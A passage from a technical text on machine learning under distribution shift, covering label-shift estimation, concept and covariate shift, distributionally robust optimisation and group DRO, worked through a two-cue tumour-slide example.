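Liu, Fan and colleagues study density ratios that are unbounded but have a finite mean square. Most earlier theory assumed that the ratio was either bounded or known exactly. They first estimate the density of the target relative to a mixture of source and target, which can't exceed $1/\alpha$ if the target makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the mixture. They then cap this estimate and convert it back into an ordinary ratio. The cap adds some bias but lowers the variance. They prove near-optimal convergence for regression, assuming that the relative ratio is smooth and that the amount of unlabelled data grows fast enough with the amount of labelled data.

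Weighting does not change which model is best if the model class contains the true $P(Y\mid X)$ and the loss rewards accurate probabilities. The true $P(Y\mid X)$ then minimises the expected loss at every input, so it is the best model for any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024), in the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, also attributes this analysis to Shimodaira. Weighting changes the best model only when the class is too simple to be right everywhere, as when one fits a straight line to a curve and has to choose where it should fit well.

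### Estimating a change in label proportions

Lipton and colleagues imagine developers who train a pneumonia predictor in August, on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. The predictor flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. Because it makes mistakes, the true rate is probably not 5%, but the developers can estimate it under label shift.

Suppose the predictor flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of the others. Both rates depend only on what X-rays look like given the label, so they are the same in January. If $q$ is the January rate of pneumonia, then

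$$0.60\,q+0.0004\,(1-q)=0.05$$

which gives $q\approx0.083$. Pneumonia is about 83 times as common as in the training data, and its absence is 0.92 times as common. These ratios can serve as weights in training, or they can correct the predictor's outputs directly. A patient to whom the August model gives a 10% chance of pneumonia has a 91% chance in January, because the odds rise by a factor of 90.

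With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability, in the source, that the predictor returns class $i$ and the true class is $j$. This table is the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be how often the predictor returns class $i$ on the target, and let $w_j=Q(Y=j)/P(Y=j)$. Then

$$\mu=Cw\quad\text{and so}\quad w=C^{-1}\mu$$

Developers can estimate $C$ from held-out labelled source data and $\mu$ from unlabelled target data. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, and $C$ must be invertible, which it isn't if the predictor can't tell some classes apart. The predictor doesn't otherwise need to be unbiased or accurate. The method uses only the predictor's outputs, so images can have any number of pixels.

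The estimate is less reliable for rare classes. A training set of 10,000 X-rays would include about ten cases of pneumonia from which to estimate the 60%. If the real figure were 50%, the January rate would be 9.9%, not 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with the inverse square of the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, which for a perfect predictor is the frequency of the rarest class.

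Other estimators also use a predictor's outputs. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes one that adds a penalty to pull the weights towards 1. It also describes an older one, which Saerens and others introduced in 2002, that chooses the weights by maximum likelihood, using the predictor's output probabilities instead of its final answers. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) addresses regression, where the label is a number and the label weights form a function that has to be estimated.

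### The two-cue example under each assumption

A tumour changes the look of the tissue, so label shift seems the natural assumption for the tumour model. In the two-cue example, however, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds. The labels are equally common everywhere, but the third hospital's staining habits change how colour depends on the label. When both cues point to label 1, the chance that the label is 1 in the pooled sources is

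$$\frac{0.75\times0.85}{0.75\times0.85+0.25\times0.15}\approx0.94$$

and on the target, where colour matches 10% of the time, it is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.10}{0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.90}=0.25$$

This is concept shift in the observed inputs. Suppose the developers assume covariate shift anyway and use the third hospital's unlabelled slides to compute weights. The support overlaps and the weights are moderate, so nothing looks amiss:

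| Cues | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Colour right, source | Colour right, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 67.5% | 30% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% |
| Disagree | 32.5% | 70% | 2.15 | 65% | 4% |

A weight multiplies all the examples with a given combination of cues by the same factor, whatever their labels, so it can't change which label is in the majority for that combination. "Follow colour" therefore still has the lowest weighted source risk, at 0.26 compared with 0.47 for "follow shape", but its true target risk is 0.90, compared with 0.25 for "follow shape". Weighting has widened the apparent advantage of colour because it emphasises the images on which the cues disagree, and colour is the better guide to those images in the source.

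The guarantees would also have been falsely reassuring, because each is correct for the targets its assumption allows, but neither assumption allows the third hospital. Under covariate shift, the worst target for "follow colour" consists entirely of images on which the cues disagree, and the rule's risk there is 0.35. Under label shift, its risk is 0.15 whatever the share of tumours, because colour is equally accurate for both labels.

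The confusion-matrix method gives no warning if the developers apply it to "follow colour". That rule returns each label half the time at every hospital, so the method correctly estimates that the proportion of tumours hasn't changed, and it does not change the predictor. But a rule that reports a tumour only when both cues indicate one would report tumours on 15% of the third hospital's slides, and from this the method would estimate the proportion of tumours at 19%. Under label shift, the two rules would have given the same estimate.

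### What the classification depends on

Unlabelled target data can therefore sometimes rule out label shift. If only the share of tumours had changed, the cues would still agree on 67.5% of slides, but they agree on 30%. Passing this check is only weak evidence for label shift, because a hospital could reverse every label and leave the inputs unchanged.

Covariate shift is harder to test because it is compatible with any distribution of inputs, so detecting a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ requires target labels. Data from several labelled sources help a little. When both cues indicate label 1, the label is 1 in 96% of cases at the first hospital and 92% at the second, so with enough slides the developers could discover that $P(Y\mid X)$ differs slightly between the two. They still couldn't tell how much it would differ at the third.

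The type of shift also depends on which variables the data include. If the tumour data contained only shape, there would be no shift. If they contained only colour, the distribution of inputs would stay the same and only the distribution of labels given inputs would change. If they contained shape, colour and which way each hospital stains its suspicious slides, the chance of a tumour given all three might be nearly the same everywhere, and the concept shift would become covariate shift. But no source hospital shares the third hospital's staining habit, so the supports wouldn't overlap and importance weighting would still fail.

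A change in the mix of patients (a subpopulation shift) can also be either covariate shift or concept shift. If tumours look different in older people, a rise in the patients' average age is covariate shift when age is one of the model's inputs, and generally concept shift when it isn't.

Selecting which examples to keep can also cause a shift that is hard to classify. Tamang and colleagues mention a handwriting data set whose makers discard illegible characters. People write some characters illegibly more often than others, so this changes how common each character is. It isn't label shift, because the remaining examples of each character are neater than the discarded ones. It would be covariate shift only if the probability that an illegible image is a given character were the same in both domains, and this can't be checked because the training data contain no illegible images.

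### Which shifts occur in tables of data

Concept shift is common in tabular data, where each row is a person or an event and each column a recorded feature, probably because some variables are missing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on five data sets from the US census and from traffic records, then tested them mainly on other states or cities. They split each drop in accuracy into two parts by comparing source and target on inputs common in both. They attributed the part due to different labels on those shared inputs to concept shift, and the rest to a change in the inputs.

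Concept shift accounted for over half of the fall in accuracy in 87% of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 80%). A model that predicts whether a taxi ride will last more than half an hour lost 16.1 points between New York and Bogotá, all because of concept shift. By contrast, when the researchers created a shift by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians, concept shift explained none of the 11.2-point fall. The 87% figure covers only large falls in accuracy on economic and traffic data, so it doesn't show how common concept shift is among all changes of domain, including those that do little harm.

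One model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California. The researchers found that labels differed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education, and guessed that language was involved, because most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency from the original survey to the inputs, the gap shrank to 2.1 points, so the missing variable had apparently caused much of the concept shift. Adding it brought no significant improvement when they applied the model to South Dakota.

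The rankings of the 22 learning methods varied from shift to shift, and methods designed for robustness had no consistent advantage. Source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly where concept shift dominated. Across thousands of model configurations, source accuracy explained 19% of the variance in target accuracy for the move to Puerto Rico, compared with 84% for the artificial change in age.

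*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the same paper, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. It again finds that concept shift is the most prevalent kind and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 7,650 pairs and also finds that concept shift is the most prevalent kind in tabular data, but reports that changes in the inputs dominate in images. The studies share authors and rely heavily on the same census data, so they are less independent than the number of pairs suggests.

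Zeng and colleagues also try to supply some of the context that the missing variables would have provided. They use a language model to turn each row into a list of numbers that reflects what the columns mean, and they can add a description of the domain.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so researchers who work with images often divide shifts differently. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) assumes that some features, such as an aeroplane's form, determine the label in the same way everywhere, and that others, such as its colour or whether it is flying, do not. These other features can shift in two ways. In diversity shift, some values of a feature occur only in training or only at test time. In correlation shift, the values occur in both, but their relation to the label changes.

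For a feature with values $z$, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values that occur in only one of the two domains and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. For features with discrete values, the definitions are

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\sum_{z\in\mathcal{S}}|P(z)-Q(z)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\sum_{z\in\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\,\sum_y|P(y\mid z)-Q(y\mid z)|$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift each lie between 0 and 1. In the two-cue example, colour has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.75, the difference between the 85% and 10% rates at which it matches the label. If the third hospital used only stains that neither source had used, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0.

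Diversity shift is thus a lack of overlapping support, and correlation shift is concept shift in one feature, though not necessarily in the whole image. In Arjovsky's pictures of cows and camels, the relation between grass and label can change, but the animal's shape always determines the label, so the distribution of labels given the full image stays the same. A picture of a cow on a beach can therefore be an example of both covariate shift in the whole image and correlation shift in the background.

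Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other methods on four data sets dominated by diversity shift, including the Camelyon17 tumour slides, and three dominated by correlation shift. One of the latter is Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in red or green whose relation between colour and label reverses at test time. On each data set, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above the error bar around ERM's, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. Five methods had a higher total than ERM on one group of data sets, and all five had a lower total on the other:

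| Method | What it does in training | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Mutes the features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Makes features similarly distributed across domains | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | Penalises differences in risk between domains | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the highest risk among domains | −1 | +1 |

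The pattern is suggestive, but most of the differences behind it are small. RSC averaged 71.1% on the diversity group, compared with 70.5% for ERM. The positive scores of VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where VREx reached 56.3%, GroupDRO 32.5% and ERM 29.9%. On CelebA, a data set of face photographs, all three were within half a point of one another. The error bars came from three repetitions of each experiment, and on one data set ERM's error bar was so narrow that a lead of 0.1 points counted as a win.

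Ye and colleagues suggest measuring both kinds of shift and choosing a method accordingly. But they estimate the shifts with a network trained to distinguish labelled source examples from labelled target examples, and for Colored MNIST and CelebA they also used data from the test domain to choose each method's settings. A developer who has only the two source hospitals' slides can do neither. The developer has to judge from knowledge of hospitals whether the third is more likely to use an unfamiliar stain or a familiar one differently.

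## Robustness to every distribution near the training one

A developer who can't say what kind of shift to expect may still be willing to say how large it could be. DRO over a ball rests on that sort of assumption. With the training distribution $P$ as the centre, the developer picks a distance $D$ between distributions and a radius $\rho$, and minimises the worst-case risk over every distribution within the radius:

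$$\min_f\ \max_{Q:\ D(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(f)$$

If the target distribution lies in the ball, the chosen predictor's risk on it is at most this minimum. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe one version of the method as importance weighting without a known target. It needs no target data, not even unlabelled inputs. It also allows the joint distribution of inputs and labels to change, so it assumes neither covariate shift nor label shift. They acknowledge that the robust predictor is not guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts milder than the worst one in the ball.

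### What each ball contains

The version they study measures distance with an f-divergence. Let $w=Q/P$ be the density ratio for an input and its label together, and let $\phi$ be a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$ (the "f" of the name, renamed because $f$ is the predictor here). Then

$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[\phi(w)]$$

With $\phi(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ this is the chi-square divergence, and with $\phi(w)=w\log w$ it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both require $Q$ to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under $P$, so the ball contains only reweightings of what occurs in training. If the centre is a sample of slides, the ball contains only reweightings of those slides, the most extreme of which puts all the weight on a single slide. The ball never includes a stain that no source hospital uses, however large the radius.

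One can also limit the density ratio directly, to at most $1/\alpha$. The worst distribution within this limit gives a weight of $1/\alpha$ to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, and a weight of zero to the rest. Its risk is the mean loss of that worst fraction, which people in finance call the conditional value at risk (CVaR). There is a convenient formula for it, where $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative values count as zero:

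$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

To see why the formula holds, take any allowed weights $w$ and any number $\eta$. The weights average 1, so $\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell]=\eta+\mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)]$. Since $w$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, this is at most the expression in braces. The two are equal when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest and $w$ takes its maximum above that point. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, and developers can minimise it over the predictor and $\eta$ together.

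Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar formula for divergences whose $\phi$ grows like $w^k$, with $k>1$:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+c\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^{k_*}]\big)^{1/k_*}\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},\quad c=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}$$

The chi-square divergence has $k=2$, and CVaR is the limit as $k \to \infty$. In each case only losses above the cut-off $\eta$ count, so guarding against these shifts means reducing the loss on the hardest part of the training distribution.

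Two other balls also allow new examples. In a contamination ball, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the target is distributed like the training data and the remaining $\varepsilon$ can be anything, so the worst-case risk is $(1-\varepsilon)R_P(f)+\varepsilon\sup\ell$. A total variation ball allows any $Q$ that changes no event's probability by more than $\varepsilon$. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) explains how both balls relate to CVaR. CVaR comes from deleting examples with low losses, contamination from adding examples with the highest possible loss, and total variation permits both. If the loss has no upper limit, any ball that allows contamination has an infinite worst-case risk, so its users have to restrict where the new examples can lie.

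Wasserstein balls let examples move. The developer chooses a distance $d$ between examples, and the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$:

$$W(Q,P)=\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(Z,Z')\big]$$

where the minimum covers all ways of pairing examples $Z$ from $P$ with examples $Z'$ from $Q$. A slightly bluer stain that no training slide has is now inside the ball. Suppose that the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). Moving each example to its partner then raises the average loss by at most $L$ times the average distance moved, so every $Q$ in the ball satisfies

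$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+L\rho$$

The bound is useful if $L$ is small. For images, 0–1 loss jumps at the boundary between classes, so no finite $L$ exists and developers must use a smoother loss. Wasserstein DRO is also harder to compute. Duchi and Namkoong note that it is tractable only under restrictive conditions, and regard f-divergence balls as more practical for large problems.

### Two meanings of the radius

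Much of the theory of DRO doesn't concern new test distributions at all. A finite sample differs by chance from the distribution it came from, and a small ball around the sample can allow for this. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a chi-square ball of radius $\rho/n$ around a sample of $n$ examples. If $\bar\ell$ is the average loss on the sample and $s^2$ its variance, the worst-case risk is

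$$\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}$$

minus a correction of order $1/n$, which is often zero.

To derive this result, let the weight of example $i$ be $1/n+u_i$, where the $u_i$ sum to zero. The radius requires $\sum u_i^2\le 2\rho/n^2$, and the reweighted average exceeds $\bar\ell$ by $\sum u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this excess is at most $\sqrt{2\rho/n^2}\,\sqrt{ns^2}$, which is the square root above. The excess reaches that value when the $u_i$ are proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$, provided that this makes no weight negative.

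Minimising the worst case over this small ball therefore penalises the standard deviation of the loss as well as its mean. Penalising the standard deviation directly would generally make the optimisation problem non-convex and hard to solve, but the robust version stays convex whenever the loss is. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the resulting predictor's true risk on the training distribution is at most its worst-case risk on the sample plus a term of order $\rho/n$, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $\rho$ increases.

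Robustness to a real shift requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, because more slides from the first two hospitals don't make the third any more like them. The formula is the same with $\rho$ in place of $\rho/n$, as long as no weight becomes negative, but the size of the penalty is very different. With $n=10{,}000$ pooled images from the two-cue example and $\rho=3$, the radius $\rho/n$ is 0.0003, and the worst-case risk of "follow colour" is 0.159, compared with an ordinary risk of 0.15. The third hospital lies at a chi-square divergence of 2.21 from the pooled data, more than 7,000 times that radius.

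A fixed radius can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) show that the learned predictor's worst-case risk approaches the best possible at the usual rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ for $k\ge 2$, but more slowly for smaller $k$, where the ball contains more extreme reweightings. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as many examples rather than four times. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better.

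A claim that a model is "distributionally robust" may therefore mean only that its developers allowed for sampling error.

### The two-cue example

Images with a misleading colour are 0.90/0.15 = 6 times as common at the third hospital as in the pooled training data, and images with a correct colour are 0.10/0.85 ≈ 0.12 times as common. Shape is right 75% of the time in both groups, so no combination of shape, colour and label has a density ratio above 6.

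Suppose the developers somehow know this number and allow every distribution with a density ratio of at most 6. The worst one for a given rule multiplies the probability of its mistakes by 6, or makes every answer a mistake if that comes first. For a rule whose training error is $r$, the worst-case error is therefore

$$\min(1,\,6r)$$

This gives 0.90 for "follow colour" and 1 for "follow shape", so the developers choose colour. The CVaR formula with $\alpha=1/6$ gives the same two values.

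The guarantee of 0.90 is correct, and the third hospital attains it exactly. "Follow shape" fares worse on paper because the ball also contains a hospital where shape is always wrong, which takes a density ratio of only 4. Nothing in the definition of the ball reflects the developers' belief that the match between shape and label is stable. Other distances lead to the same choice when the radius is just large enough to include the third hospital:

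| Ball | Radius needed | Follow colour | Follow shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 6 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Chi-square divergence | 2.21 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Contamination | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Total variation | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein, changing either cue costs 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The Wasserstein row assumes that labels can't change. Predicting by coin toss still has a worst-case risk of 0.50 in every row. Taking the worst case over a ball large enough to contain the real shift is therefore almost as pessimistic as having no restriction.

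### Why f-divergence balls reproduce ERM

The two-cue result is an instance of a theorem in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016). With 0–1 loss, the worst-case risk over any f-divergence ball increases with the ordinary risk. As long as the lowest worst-case risk is below 1, the same classifiers minimise both. If it is 1, every classifier has a worst-case risk of 1, so minimising it doesn't favour any of them.

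The reason is that 0–1 loss sorts examples into only two kinds, those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose its error rate is $r$ in training and a reweighting raises it to $q$. Because $\phi$ is convex, the reweighting with the smallest divergence gives all the mistakes one common weight, $q/r$, and all the correct answers another. The worst-case risk is then the largest $q$ for which

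$$r\,\phi\Big(\frac{q}{r}\Big)+(1-r)\,\phi\Big(\frac{1-q}{1-r}\Big)\le\rho$$

This condition depends only on $r$, not on which images the classifier gets wrong or whether a single hospital or stain could account for all the errors.

Because 0–1 loss is hard to optimise, developers train with a smoother substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that the problem largely remains. With unlimited data, an unrestricted model class and the usual substitute losses, DRO still leads to the classifier that is most accurate on the training distribution. With finite data and any differentiable two-class model, a solution of the DRO problem also solves an ERM problem with a steeper loss that penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss can make the model more sensitive to outliers without making its classifications more robust.

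They tested linear classifiers on eight data sets, using KL balls of radius 0.5 and 50 random splits of each set. DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight, for example 30.8% against 25.2% on a set of satellite images. By the theorem, its worst-case error under 0–1 loss must then have been at least as high as ERM's, although that is the error one would want DRO to reduce.

However, the theorem doesn't make DRO and ERM identical in practice. In regression, where developers can train and test with the same loss, large errors count for more than small ones and DRO does change the result. A steeper loss can also change a simple classifier that cannot fit every group. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups defined by label and by the identities mentioned.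 ERM scored 2.2% on its worst group, while CVaR scored 23.0% and chi-square DRO 24.7%, so both robust classifiers still got more than three quarters of their worst group wrong. Average accuracy fell from 89.1% with ERM to 83.5% with CVaR and 79.8% with chi-square DRO.

### Restricting the shape of the ball

Hu and colleagues blame the freedom to weight every example separately, and their remedy is to tie the weights together. The developers sort the training examples into categories, and only the proportions of the categories may change. With $\phi(w)=(w-1)^2$ and a moderate radius $\delta$, the worst-case risk becomes

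$$R(f)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,\big(R_z(f)-R(f)\big)^2}$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of category $z$ in training and $R_z(f)$ is the risk within it. The second term is the standard deviation of risk across categories, so two classifiers with the same overall error can now have different worst cases.

In the two-cue example, suppose the categories are images whose colour matches the label and images whose colour doesn't. "Follow colour" is always right in one category and always wrong in the other, and its worst-case risk at a density ratio of 6 is still 0.90. "Follow shape" has a risk of 0.25 in both, so its worst-case risk falls from 1 to 0.25 and the developers choose it. (Group DRO, covered in the next section, extends this idea.) They could reach the same choice with a Wasserstein ball by counting a change of shape as a larger distance than a change of colour. If changing shape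 counts as 2 and changing colour as 1, the third hospital is still at a distance of 0.75, but the worst-case risk of "follow shape" is only $0.25+0.75/2=0.625$. Both versions rely on the developers knowing that colour is the unreliable cue. Anchor regression, described later, instead takes the likely directions of shift from differences between training domains.

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, ordinary DRO and their structured version of DRO when the class proportions may change. On a set of census records, the worst-case error over such changes was 30.4% for both ERM and ordinary DRO, and 19.1% for structured DRO. With the proportions unchanged, structured DRO had a higher error than ERM, 18.7% against 15.3%. Structured DRO had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets and was 0.1 points behind ERM on the other. They scored all the methods with the same categories, divergence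 and radius that structured DRO had used in training, so these results show that it achieves its aim when its assumption holds.

### Outliers and contamination

Any method that emphasises high losses also emphasises mislabelled and corrupted examples. Outlier-robust DRO therefore treats the training distribution as a mixture of a clean distribution and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outliers, and seeks robustness around the clean one. But a high loss can come from either a corrupt example or a rare but genuine one. In the two-cue example, the rule "follow colour" misclassifies the 15% of images whose colour misleads, and a developer who discarded these as outliers would conclude that colour predicts the label perfectly.

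Chen and colleagues take the opposite case, where the training data are clean and contamination appears at test time. To keep the worst-case risk finite, they allow contamination only inside a bounded region, learned from the data, that contains a stated share of the training distribution with high confidence. They trained a linear model of California house prices on the eastern half of the data and tested it on the westernmost 20%. The mean absolute error was about \$107,000 with their method, compared with \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, \$127,000 for ERM and \$130,000 for CVaR, which only reweights the training data. Their method also replaced the raw training sample with a fitted statistical model, so the gain may not come entirely from the change of ball.

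On CivilComments, they combined contamination with changes in the proportions of the known groups and reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 45.6% for group DRO alone and 2.2% for ERM. Most of the improvement over ERM came from using the group labels, which CVaR and the chi-square ball don't use.

### Generative ambiguity sets

A Wasserstein ball admits unfamiliar images, but many may be ones that no hospital would produce. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) proposes allowing only distributions that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model learns to generate realistic examples by removing random noise in small steps. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) extends the method to other generative models and calls it GAS-DRO.

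The allowed set contains every distribution $P_\theta$ that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a budget $\varepsilon$. This loss measures how badly the generator recovers training examples from altered versions of them. If $P$ is the training distribution, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is provably at most the reconstruction loss plus terms that don't depend on $\theta$. Ordinary KL balls instead bound $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ is the target distribution. That divergence is infinite if the target contains anything that training lacks. The reversed divergence is infinite only if the target lacks something that occurs in training, so the generator may add new kinds of example.

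Training alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to adjust the generator so that its examples have a high loss under the current predictor, with a penalty that grows whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget. The second trains the predictor on the generated examples.

The main experiment predicts the hourly carbon intensity of electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour. The training data were 438 sequences from one Californian region in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets, of 312 sequences each, came from the same region in 2021 and 2022 and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom in 2021–2024. The errors are mean squared errors, first averaged over the test sets and then on the worst of them:

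| Method | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no DRO | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball, distributions from a generative model (P-DRO) | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Wasserstein ball inside a generative model (DRAGEN) | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO's average error was 64% below that of ERM, and it had the lowest error on every test set. Adding generated data without worst-case training also gave a lower average error than ordinary DRO with either a KL or a Wasserstein ball, so some of the benefit comes from more varied data. The table has no error bars. The 2025 paper reports the same averages for the methods it covers, so it isn't an independent test. Training GAS-DRO took 1,897 seconds, compared with 143 for ERM.

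Wen and Yang also trained networks on 4,096 handwritten digits from MNIST, then tested them on MNIST, the postal digits of USPS, and corrupted versions of both. GAS-DRO averaged 71.5% accuracy, DRAGEN 68.3% and ERM 62.0%. On the original USPS digits, GAS-DRO scored 71.8% and ERM 60.2%. These results are encouraging, but the two tasks are modest and the networks were far smaller than those in current use.

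The theoretical guarantee depends on whether the generator can produce the relevant target distributions. If the closest distribution it can produce within its budget is a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ from the true worst case, the Lipschitz bound adds $L\Gamma$ to the error in estimating the worst-case risk. The divergence bound alone also does not distinguish a stable cue from an unstable one. In the two-cue example, the third hospital has a reversed KL divergence of 1.55. Over all distributions within that limit, the worst-case risk is 0.90 for "follow colour" and 0.94 for "follow shape". If the generator could produce every combination of shape, colour and label, the developers would therefore have no reason to choose shape unless they restricted the generator further.

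### Choosing the radius

Since the training data alone can't determine the radius, Chen and colleagues treat their contamination level $\varepsilon$ as a budget to tune. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question.

The usual substitute is to validate on data chosen to differ from the rest. Duchi and Namkoong suggest splitting the training data unevenly, for instance by label or by loss, and using the differences between the parts to stand in for future shifts. For the house prices, Chen and colleagues held out geographical blocks within the eastern region. Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate both the ordinary risk and its variation across categories, then raising the radius as long as the gain in stability seems worth the drop in ordinary accuracy. All three approaches require the developer to decide which differences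 within the data resemble future shifts.

Wen and Yang chose a budget of 0.015 because it gave the best average result over their validation data sets. When they varied it, a smaller budget kept the generated data too close to the training data, and a larger one protected the predictor against irrelevant distributions. Someone who had only two years of Californian data and didn't know where the model would be used would have had little basis for choosing the same number.

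In the two-cue example, a radius estimated from the two source hospitals would be far too small. The second hospital has a density ratio of at most 1.33 to the pooled data and 2 to the first hospital, while the third has a ratio of 6 to the pool. But a better estimate would not change which rule is chosen. With 0–1 loss, "follow colour" has the lower worst-case risk at every ratio up to 6.67, and above that both rules have a worst-case risk of 1. If the developers split by loss, as suggested, and validated on the images that "follow colour" gets wrong, "follow shape" would score better because it is right on 75% of them, though no choice of radius would have produced that rule as a candidate.

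The radius can still help describe a finished model. A hospital that accepts an error rate of 30% could use "follow colour" wherever the density ratio is at most 2, and "follow shape" wherever it is at most 1.2. These limits are correct for arbitrary reweightings, but they rank the rules in the wrong order for a hospital that differs from the training data only in its stains.

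## Robustness to changes in the mix of known groups

The structured version of DRO that Hu and colleagues proposed allows only the proportions of known groups to change. Such a change is called subpopulation shift. A new hospital may treat more patients over 80, for instance, while those patients' slides look the same as at the old hospitals. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions within the groups, the allowed set contains every mixture

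$$Q=\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g,\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1$$

A predictor's risk on a mixture is the average of its group risks, weighted by the shares $q_g$. An average can't exceed its largest term, and a target that consists entirely of the worst group reaches that limit. Therefore

$$\max_Q R_Q(f)=\max_g R_{P_g}(f)$$

The worst-case loss over infinitely many test distributions is thus the highest of the $m$ group losses, each of which the developers can estimate from labelled training examples. Group DRO means choosing the predictor that minimises this maximum. With 0–1 loss, this predictor has the highest worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Unlike structured DRO, group DRO has no radius, so any group may make up any share of the target.

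### Two ways to group the same images

In the two-cue example, the developers could group the training images by hospital, or by whether the colour matches the label:

| Grouping | Group | Follow colour | Follow shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hospital | First hospital | 90% | 75% |
| By hospital | Second hospital | 80% | 75% |
| By colour | Colour matches the label | 100% | 75% |
| By colour | Colour misleads | 0% | 75% |

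When the groups are hospitals, group DRO selects "follow colour" because it has the higher worst-group accuracy, 80% against 75%. "Follow colour" is then right on 10% of the third hospital's slides. The guarantee of 80% covers only mixtures of data from the first two hospitals, and the third hospital's data is not such a mixture.

With the colour grouping, which also led structured DRO to choose shape, "follow shape" has a worst-group accuracy of 75%, compared with 0% for "follow colour". The mixtures now include every rate of colour match from 0% to 100%, and the third hospital is one of them, with one matching image for every nine misleading ones. No other rule built from the two cues, even a randomised one, has a higher worst-group accuracy, because any rule's accuracies on the two groups sum to at most 150%.

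The images and training method are the same in both cases, but the developers' choice of groups determines which shifts the method allows for. Grouping by colour requires them to record the colour of every training image, although the finished model doesn't need that record.

### The algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the standard algorithm for training neural networks this way. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starts with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

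1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example $(x,y)$ from it.
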